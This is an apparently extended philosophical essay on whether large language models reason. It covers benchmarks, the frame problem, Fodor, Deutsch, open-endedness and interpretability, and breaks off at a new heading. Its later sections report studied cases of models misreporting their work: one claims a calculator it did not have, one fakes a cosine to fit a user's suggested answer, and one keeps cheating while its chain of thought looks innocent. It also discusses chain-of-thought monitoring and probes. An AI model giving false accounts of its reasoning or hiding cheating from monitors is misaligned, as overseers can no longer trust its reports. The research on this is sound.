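Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with words and symbols. This suggests that the main trouble is in seeing. A person who misreads a sign without her glasses can still reason well from what she thinks it says, but more thinking won't correct the misreading. Commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* discussed a similar failure in early 2026. Models could draw a good possum and label its body parts, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. One commenter thought this showed that models know only text and not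 the world. Another replied that developers had mostly added vision to language models afterwards, and expected better engineering to fix the problem within a few years. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

Some easy questions test reasoning more directly. Mitchell describes an earlier study, also from Apple, that added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Every model in the study did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. A system that subtracts the five smaller kiwis has apparently learned that the numbers in a word problem are meant to be used,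 which is true of most word problems. Schoolchildren learn this too, and some would also subtract the five.

### A different shape of reasoning

Mitchell calls the abilities of current models "jagged" because the models do very well on some problems but fail unexpectedly on others that seem similar. She takes their odd mistakes as evidence that whatever inner models of the world they have are not like ours.

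Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that AI is unlike us but deny that its odd mistakes show a lack of intelligence. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They think it is a mistake to rank all minds on a single scale, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. A test of echolocation, for example, could make humans look very stupid compared with dolphins.

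If intelligence lay on a single scale, one absurd mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, could show that a system was far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. A creature that didn't see the illusion might find this ridiculous, but it would be wrong to conclude that we aren't intelligent.

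People make similar mistakes in reasoning. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball costs five cents. We say that people who get this wrong answered too quickly, not that they can't reason, and most of them see the mistake once someone points it out.

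This comparison suggests that instead of counting a system's odd mistakes, we should ask whether it will correct them when it gets the chance and whether they have a pattern we can understand. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research on pictures that look normal to us but that neural networks consistently mislabel. The researchers found that the networks were responding to real features of the pictures that people can't see, so these mistakes come from a method that works but differs from ours.

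Their view also counts against the enthusiasts. If having one ability doesn't imply having the others, a high score in physics is evidence only of ability in physics and similar calculations, and we have to test everything else separately. The blog post *Turing cycles* makes the related point that "human-level intelligence" is a mix of different abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

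If reasoning as humans do means reaching the same results, the best models come close on well-defined problems in words and symbols, and in some fields they do better than most experts. If it means going through similar steps, their uneven performance is evidence that they don't. So is the finding by Morosi and colleagues that some models apply the logical rule for "if" perfectly but miss what people ordinarily mean by the word. This is evidence only that the steps are different, not that the models aren't reasoning at all. We would expect a system that wasn't reasoning to fail on unfamiliar problems with many dependent steps, and the best models now do well on them.

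Tests with checkable answers are badly suited to finding another kind of unevenness. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted it to do. Exam candidates are told what to find, but outside exams people often have to work that out for themselves.

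## Why is open-ended reasoning said to be missing?

Reasoning is open-ended when nobody has fixed the problem, the relevant facts or the aim beforehand. A man who comes home to a wet kitchen floor has to decide whether it needs explaining, which of the thousands of things he knows might explain it, and whether to look for the cause or just mop the floor. The claim that machines can't reason like this is much older than computers.

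### Descartes's universal instrument

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes considered how we could tell a machine that imitated a person from a real one. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even cry out in pain when touched in a certain place, but he thought no machine could give a sensible answer to "whatever is said in its presence, as the dullest of men can do". He also expected that a machine that did some things better than we do would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal it was a machine. He wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use in any situation, whereas a machine needs a specially arranged part for every action.

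Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that large language models appear to challenge Descartes's claim about speech. Turing had already undermined the argument behind it. His universal machine is a single fixed mechanism that can carry out any program, so it doesn't need a new part for each task. Descartes could have replied that somebody still has to write a new program for each task. That was true of most software until recently, but a language model uses the same parameters to translate a poem and to look for a mistake in a contract.

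The modern form of Descartes's suspicion is that a model has memorised an enormous number of patterns instead of acquiring a general ability. On this view, models do well on tasks that resemble their training examples but are unreliable on others. Some evidence supports this. Millière and Buckner report that models that solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on variations of the old question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

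But human reason isn't an entirely universal instrument either. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. Many fail a logic puzzle about letters and numbers but do better when the same puzzle is about catching under-age drinkers. Language models show similar effects. If relying on familiar content showed that a system can't reason, it would also show that most people can't.

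The philosopher Vincent Carchidi has revived Descartes's test in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ground of Reason* (Wayfarer, 2025), a post on a philosophy forum, summarises his case. Carchidi says that a person's surroundings prompt her remarks without causing them, and that the remarks are still appropriate, as when something reminds her of an old friend. A language model's outputs, by contrast, depend entirely on its training data and its algorithm.

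A physicalist can't accept this contrast as it stands. What the woman says has causes too, in her brain and her past, even if her surroundings alone don't determine it. The prompt alone doesn't determine what a chatbot produces either. A real difference is that a chatbot normally waits for someone to type something, but engineers could easily change that.

### The frame problem

A general-purpose reasoner has to pick out the few facts that matter now from everything it knows. AI researchers discovered how hard this is when they tried to program it, and the difficulty is now called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the name to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who used it for a narrow problem in logic.

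Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the object is now in the garden, but it can't prove that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Programmers could add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 such rules. Researchers eventually devised logics in which things stay as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary, and this technical problem is now more or less solved.

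Philosophers borrowed the name for a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces with a story about three robots. The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had that information but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

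The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They then give a third robot a method for telling relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb goes off too.

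The third robot fails because it has to consider each fact to decide that the fact isn't worth considering. People somehow avoid this. Dennett points out that he can make a midnight snack without going through the vast amount of knowledge he relies on, including that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle.

Dennett thought the frame problem arises for anyone who thinks people are physical and wants to explain how they think, not just for AI researchers. In his opinion, dualists avoid it only because they don't try to explain how thinking works. If physicalism is true, every brain that plans a snack is a physical system that copes with the problem, so the problem can't show that no physical system can cope with it. It might still show that brains don't do so by computing.

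### Fodor on relevance

Jerry Fodor drew roughly that conclusion, although he was a physicalist and had done much to develop the computational theory of mind. He thought computation explained specialised processes, such as picking out words in a stream of speech. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that it would not explain general thinking, in which people weigh evidence from many sources and decide what to do.

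*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) quotes an example from Fodor. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to fly, drive or walk. The thought's importance depends on your other thoughts. Yet on the classical theory, a mental computation responds only to a thought's form, as a program responds to the letters in a sentence, and the form of "no wind tomorrow" is the same whichever plan you have. Fodor asked how a process that detects only form could respond to importance.

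Ludwig and Schneider contend that the argument is self-defeating because one of its premises is false by Fodor's own definitions. Something with a fixed form can have different effects. A key keeps the same shape but opens one door and not another. Similarly, a program could compare "no wind tomorrow" with each step of a plan and find a conflict with sailing but none with driving.

A more stubborn problem is the time reasoning would take. Fodor held that when people form beliefs, anything they know could turn out to be relevant. When someone plans a trip, the price of a plane ticket might matter, and so might a cousin's wedding or a rumour about a strike. A program would have to make about 500 billion comparisons to check every pair among a million beliefs, and it would still miss the problem when a plan fails only because of three or four facts in combination.

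Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, replied that Fodor had set the standard for human reasoning too high. The best examples of finding unexpected connections come from science, where whole communities have worked for centuries. One person using common sense does nothing so impressive, and may well fail to check the forecast before sailing. *On Fodor's Problem* argues that flexible human thought could be built from specialised parts whose computations finish in a reasonable time.

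Fodor accepted that people cut their thinking short, but said this doesn't explain how they choose what to think about before they stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this problem with a search engine. In a fraction of a second, the engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to see that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) go further than Fodor, concluding in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that cognition is fundamentally not computational. But even if Fodor was right about how people think, a computer might still reproduce their thinking. He criticized the theory that the mind applies rules to sentence-like symbols. A computer that simulated a brain neuron by neuron would not need that theory to be true, just as a computer can simulate the weather even though clouds don't do arithmetic.

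Language models don't fit Fodor's picture of a computer very well either. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that represent each token by mixing in information from other tokens, counting those that matter in the context more heavily. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this can connect "it" with "class" rather than "student". So a word's representation changes with its surroundings, which Fodor said a symbol's form never does. Programmers don't write the rules for what matters, because training sets the network's weights.

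That is a way of responding to relevance, but it may not always be a good one. Models have subtracted the five small kiwis from a total, even though the kiwis' size didn't affect it. Some philosophers also argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to models as a prompt in ordinary language. This is easier than the task Dennett's robots faced, because whoever writes a prompt about a battery and a bomb has already decided which facts to mention.

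### Where new ideas come from

David Deutsch is confident that thinking machines are possible. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he inferred this from his principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. But he thought the attempt to build one had made no progress in sixty years because nobody understood the ability that mattered most.

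The ability said to be missing is creating new explanations. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing, then criticising and testing their guesses, rather than by deriving them from observations. For example, apples fall because space-time is curved, but nobody could have worked that out just by watching apples fall. Deutsch thought that training a machine with rewards and punishments was hopeless because it relies on experience to supply ideas. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he argues that a thinking machine should be left free to conjecture.

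He suspected that a single idea might be all that is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". His reason was that humans create explanations and, in his view, apes don't, even though their DNA differs relatively little.

Deutsch may be right that nobody understands creativity, but engineers may not need to understand it to build it, since natural selection produced it without any understanding. His argument is most convincing for programs that people write line by line, because a programmer can't write instructions for a process she can't describe. It is less convincing for a neural network, which a computer adjusts until the network succeeds.

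The computer scientist Erik Larson made a related argument in a 2021 book, which The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* reviews. His argument concerns abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for leaping to a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. In a story by Edgar Allan Poe, for example, two women are dead, money lies untouched in plain sight, and the witnesses can't agree on which language a shrill voice was speaking. The detective guesses that the killer was an orangutan, which neither follows logically from the clues nor generalises from earlier murders. Larson argued that machine learning only detects regularities, so machines would need a major scientific breakthrough to perform abduction.

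The argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how engineers trained it. Millière and Buckner call one version of this inference the redescription fallacy, which concludes that predicting text is all a model does because developers trained it to predict text. A system might become good at predicting detective stories partly by becoming good at guessing who committed the crime. Researchers have to test a system to find out whether it has done this.

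### Who sets the goal?

The philosophers Tim Crane and Simon Rippon debated artificial general intelligence at the Central European University in Vienna in January 2026. According to Kurier's *Kann KI denken?*, Crane argued that it is impossible in principle. He reasoned that a computer program always needs a defined goal, but general intelligence has none because being general means it can't be reduced to any one task.

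Rippon answered that engineers no longer have to program intelligence step by step. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives feedback, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Engineers don't need an exact definition of intelligence as long as they can recognise intelligent behaviour.

Human evolution supports Rippon's answer. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals leave descendants, yet it produced people who can do algebra, so a narrow training goal can produce broad abilities. But the answer has a limitation, because feedback can improve performance only where a person or program can tell success from failure. Although a computer can check a proof or run code, it is much harder to give reliable feedback on whether a question was worth asking.

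The philosopher Sasha Mudd opens a 2026 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, quoted by Science and Culture Today, with a computer scientist who told an audience that intelligence is optimisation. Mudd thinks this claim revives David Hume's view that reason is the "slave of the passions" and only finds the means to whatever we want. She prefers Immanuel Kant's view that we can also use reason to ask whether an end is worth pursuing, and whether pursuing it treats other people as mere tools. For example, someone who could win a promotion by spreading a rumour can work out how to do it, but she can also decide that she does not want a promotion on those terms.

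Mudd is right that people do this, and that a definition of intelligence as efficient pursuit of a goal leaves it out. But she contrasts a rational being with a "merely mechanical" one, which is driven by earlier states. If physicalism is true, earlier states of the brain and its surroundings, perhaps together with chance, also lead a person to give up the promotion. The contrast must then be between mechanisms that revise their ends in response to reasons and mechanisms that don't, and her argument doesn't show that every computer is in the second group.

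The philosopher Yuk Hui, who also draws on Kant, holds that a machine can never give itself moral laws. According to Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he considers this impossible by definition because a machine always follows rules that someone else imposed. But people don't choose their genes or upbringing, and we still say that adults can come to reject the values their parents taught them. If these outside influences don't prevent people from rejecting the values they were given, critics need another reason to say that a machine can't do the same because its rules came from someone else.

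A follower of Hume would object to Mudd's view of people too. Hume would say that the woman gives up the promotion because she cares more about fairness than advancement, and that reason only showed her that the two conflict. If so, a machine that never judged its ultimate ends would be no worse at reasoning than we are.

### A definition to test

Critics seldom say exactly what would count as open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be how badly the observer predicts item number T after studying the first t items, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the system. Then:

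- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineer is studying a long series of aircraft designs. The series is novel to her if, when she stops after the first ten, any design she hasn't seen is eventually followed by one that would surprise her more. It is learnable if the hundredth design surprises her less after she has studied ninety than it would have after ten.

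Random static on a television fails the test because it gets no more surprising once the viewer knows it is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels keeps surprising the viewer, but it also fails because watching the earlier channels doesn't help anyone predict the next. The result also depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them.

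By this definition, AlphaGo was already open-ended in 2016, though only within the board game Go. It learned partly by playing against itself, and new versions kept making moves that surprised professional players. The professionals could improve by studying those moves, but later versions still beat them. Another system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations, but after about a month of training it produced little that was new.

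Hughes and colleagues denied that the language models of 2024 were open-ended. Developers had trained them on a fixed collection of data, and an observer who had fully modelled that data would eventually stop being surprised by their output. They added that a model may still look open-ended to people, who can't remember all of its training data, and that developers could change this with methods such as reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily, so the argument from fixed data doesn't settle whether current models are open-ended.

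The definition usefully separates being inventive from being unpredictable, but it is a poor test of whether something reasons as people do. Hughes and colleagues intend it to cover biological evolution, which doesn't reason at all. The man with the wet floor may reason well about his plumbing without producing anything that would surprise a plumber. Humanity keeps making discoveries, but most individuals don't, so a machine could fail this test and still reason like most of us.

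### What machines have now done

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026), reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

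These results are strong evidence against the idea that a machine can only recombine what it has read or stay close to familiar examples. They also count against the claim that a computer can't pick out what is relevant from a large body of knowledge. Almost any known theorem might help to prove a new one, and trying every combination would take far too long, so a system that finds the proof must have narrowed the search. A mathematician also has to guess which intermediate claims to try before she can prove anything with them, so Larson's breakthrough has either happened or wasn't necessary, at least for mathematics.

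But people chose the model's problems, whereas Bernhard Riemann came up with his hypothesis himself. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model worked from a list of about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematics also has an unusually clear standard of success. A mistaken approach to a proof eventually fails, while work based on a wrong guess about what a client wants may look fine until the client sees it.

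The Remote Labor Index tests work of that second kind. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A freelancer has to work out which details of a brief matter and when the job is done, so the rise is hard to reconcile with the view that machines can only handle closed problems. But even the best system falls short on more than half of the projects, and the client sets the aim of every project.

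ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. A machine that masters these games can discover a goal without being told it, but the designers still set that goal. Success would therefore count against the view that machines need to be told what to do, but not against Mudd's view.

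Choosing what to work on is harder to test, because there may be no agreed right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this indirectly by asking models which was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 60% or higher about 4% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

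Of these results, this one best supports the charge, because the newer models were better at solving problems but apparently no better at judging which were worth solving. It fits the difficulty with Rippon's answer, since developers can't easily give a model feedback on its taste. But the test covers a small number of proposals in one young field, where experts often disagree. It shows a weakness in particular models and gives no reason to think computers can't judge research.

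It would also be unfair to require a machine to choose its own problems before we say that it reasons. Doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor, and most employees get theirs from a manager. A machine that couldn't choose its own problems would still lack an important part of human reasoning, since someone has to decide what the students and employees should work on.

Deutsch has since said, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". He also accepts a test that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed. If a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the solution, Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis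 doesn't meet that standard, because mathematicians had been asking for one for more than 160 years. One weakness of the test is that a model that has read what physicists write could give excellent reasons for working on quantum gravity even if those reasons had nothing to do with its choice.

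## Must we see inside a machine to say that it reasons?

A model might give excellent reasons for a choice it made in a different way, so researchers may have to study its inner workings to find out how it chose. People who doubt that machines reason make two opposite complaints about those workings. One is that nobody can see why a language model answers as it does, so nobody can tell whether it reasons or only imitates people who do. The other is that engineers know how a language model works and can explain its answers without assuming that it reasons.

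The complaints concern different levels of description, so each contains some truth. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. At the top level, for example, a shop till adds up prices so that customers pay the right amount. At the middle level, it follows some procedure, perhaps adding the digits column by column and carrying. At the bottom level, its circuits switch on and off.

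Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's bottom level. They can read every parameter, repeat any calculation exactly, and change a number halfway through to see what happens. But training, rather than a programmer, produced the procedure at the middle level, and researchers mostly don't know what it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body but still has a lot to learn about how the body works. Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* of an "intellect we don't fully understand".

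### Does a known mechanism leave no room for reasoning?

Vannacci (2026) makes the second complaint in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* replying to a comment article in which Chen and colleagues judged language models by what they can do. He thinks it is a mistake to treat both people and models as black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and we have no explanation of what people do that leaves out their intelligence. For language models we do have one, he says, because we know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". He allows that artificial general intelligence may be possible, but thinks that to establish it we would need evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

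If physicalism is true, no person could meet that standard either. Everything the woman did when she worked out that the streets were wet has a complete physical explanation, though nobody can give it yet. If neuroscientists could give it in a hundred years, they wouldn't have discovered that she never reasoned. As Anscombe told Lewis, a full account of what caused a belief doesn't show that the believer had no grounds for it.

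Vannacci could repeat his remark that we got the concept of intelligence from human beings. That is a reason to keep calling people intelligent whatever we learn about how their minds work, just as learning about protons didn't lead anyone to conclude that gold wasn't gold. But it doesn't exclude machines. Once chemists knew what gold was, they could recognise it in places where nobody had thought to look, and we might recognise intelligence in machines in the same way.

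Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI to stage magic. We know that a conjurer's act isn't real magic, however astonishing it is, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. A better method only makes the illusion more convincing. Feser thinks the same is true of computers, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters can produce what a person might write. He thinks the nature of a computer's methods settles the matter directly, as a conjurer's methods do, so we don't need to weigh up which hypothesis best explains the evidence.

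But neurons respond to voltages and chemicals, not to meanings. If that kind of method can only simulate intelligence, then a brain can only simulate it too. Feser can accept this about a brain by itself, since he agrees with Ross that human thought is partly immaterial. A physicalist can't accept it, so she has to say that some systems grasp meanings even though each of their parts responds only to physical properties. She then needs some other reason to exclude computers.

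The comparison with conjurers also leaves out that people expose a trick by explaining how it was done. When a conjurer appears to saw a woman in half, she has pulled up her knees, and the feet at the other end belong to somebody else. Once we know this, we know that nobody sawed her in half. Critics of language models have seldom explained the steps behind a particular answer in a way that shows they weren't reasoning.

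A physicalist critic can repair the complaint by saying that the kind of mechanism matters. The clearest case is Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table of recorded conversations. A full description of it would contain only lookups, which would give us a reason to deny that it was thinking. A full description of the woman's brain would explain how she reasoned, because it would presumably include a state that carried the information that it had rained and combined with another state to produce a third.

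A network might predict tokens by recalling phrases, by working things out, or by both, so the term "token prediction" doesn't identify which kind of mechanism a model has. The second complaint, like the first, therefore depends on knowing the steps between input and output.

### Tracing an answer through a model

Interpretability is the extent to which people can find out from a system's inner workings why it produces its outputs. The most detailed interpretability study relevant to reasoning is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

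The network's units are hard to interpret because each is usually involved in several unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active on any given text. They labelled a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. One might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital city. For a given prompt, they traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer. They treated the result as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features there.

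Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The answer alone could not show whether the model was doing this or repeating a sentence from its training data.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento".

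The model had an intermediate result, and changing it changed the answer as we would expect from the facts about American states. A stored answer to the whole question would not behave like this. But the model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so recall and the two-step route worked in parallel.

Gottlieb and colleagues, who suspect that language models think only by association, could say that the model just associates Dallas with Texas and then Texas with Austin. The experiment doesn't refute them, because it didn't reveal a general rule of inference that works on any subject, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. But the second step depends on both the state and the request for a capital, and the researchers could alter each separately. If association can combine the two in this way, it is closer to inference than a simple link between two ideas would be.

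The model also prepared for later words. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they tried to make the model end its line with a word they had chosen, and it did so 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Even if a model only predicts the next word, it may do so partly by settling on a later one first.

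A third experiment bears on Feser's point about letters and concepts. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as common to the three languages, 20 were active on all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. The three words for "small" share no letters, so the model was not just tracking strings of letters. Feser and Searle can reply that a feature is only a number in a computer and means nothing to it. That objection applies to any computer, so no discovery about which numbers a computer uses could answer it.

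### Adding 36 and 59

The same model adds two-digit numbers correctly, but not by the method schools teach. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the total at about 92. Another set uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together these give 95.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, and adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A pupil who had memorised an answer sheet for sums would not use it to complete a list of references, so this looks like a general ability to add.

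When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People usually explain such a sum this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted the network to produce correct sums by whatever method worked.

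These findings have serious limits. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even those accounts cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute network doesn't perfectly match the original, and the method doesn't explain why the attention mechanism picks out some earlier words rather than others. We can conclude that a language model sometimes reaches an answer through intermediate steps that fit the problem, but we can't say how often or assume that newer and much larger models do the same.

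### Are the written steps the real ones?

Today's best models write out a chain of thought before answering, which seems to make their reasons much easier to see. There is a good argument that some of the reasoning must be in that text. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it has to produce a token. To go further, it has to write something down and use it later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that in such a model any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point.

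This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. A model might in principle give ordinary words private meanings, though training on human writing gives it a strong tendency to use them normally. And the argument applies only to problems that need a long series of steps. On shorter problems, the model can reach its answer without relying on the text and write out reasoning it didn't use.

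Lindsey and colleagues found examples of both kinds. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had worked this out from the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation, only what looked like a guess.

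In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so the user's answer required a cosine of 0.8. The model wrote 0.8, though the correct value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. The trace showed that it had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's "calculation" changed to match. When they repeated the test with the square root, the model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

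That comparison shows how to test a chain of thought without tracing any features. Researchers change something in the question that ought not to matter, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the result changes. If it does, a faithful chain of thought should reveal that influence. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose this kind of intervention in *Monitoring Monitorability* as one of three types of test for measuring how much a chain of thought reveals.

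Written steps can also be wrong when nothing in the task would lead the model to disguise them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines school mathematics problems whose steps can be checked as well as their answers. Correct answers often came with invalid steps, and more often on harder problems. A teacher would suspect that a pupil who handed in such work had copied the answer, or had worked it out some other way and written up the steps badly. The second explanation is at least possible for a model, because the network does much calculation that never appears in the text. But a correct answer after an invalid step is no evidence that the model *followed* the argument on the page, and anyone who offers the chain of thought as proof of reasoning has to account for such cases.

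The same paper describes earlier work in which developers penalised a model during training for writing down bad intentions. The model kept cheating at its tasks, but its chain of thought looked innocent. So a chain of thought is better evidence if nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

### Reasoning without writing

Newer models can do more before they write anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes a model better at solving problems with no chain of thought at all. One factor is lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text. If a model gives the actual next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

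exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the network's design also helped. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so that they can think for longer before producing each token of a chain of thought. The argument that long reasoning must pass through the text still holds for such a model, but it applies only to longer reasoning than before.

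OpenAI treats these results mainly as bad news for people who want to supervise AI. But the results also weaken Vannacci's contrast between predicting tokens and being intelligent, because getting better at predicting tokens made models better at solving problems without writing out steps. They also make a lack of written steps poor evidence that a model took none, just as a child who stops writing down the digits she carries has usually got better at arithmetic.

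Unwritten reasoning can still leave traces inside the network. Some experimental models carry out their intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares ways of telling whether such models, and ordinary ones, have relied on a hint. The most consistently successful method was a probe, a simple program trained to recognise a particular kind of information in a network's internal numbers. A probe applied at the point where the model gives its answer could detect reliance on the hint whether or not the earlier steps were in words. But a probe can find only what researchers have trained it to look for, and detecting that a model relied on a hint does not give a full account of its reasons.

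### How well do people know their own reasons?

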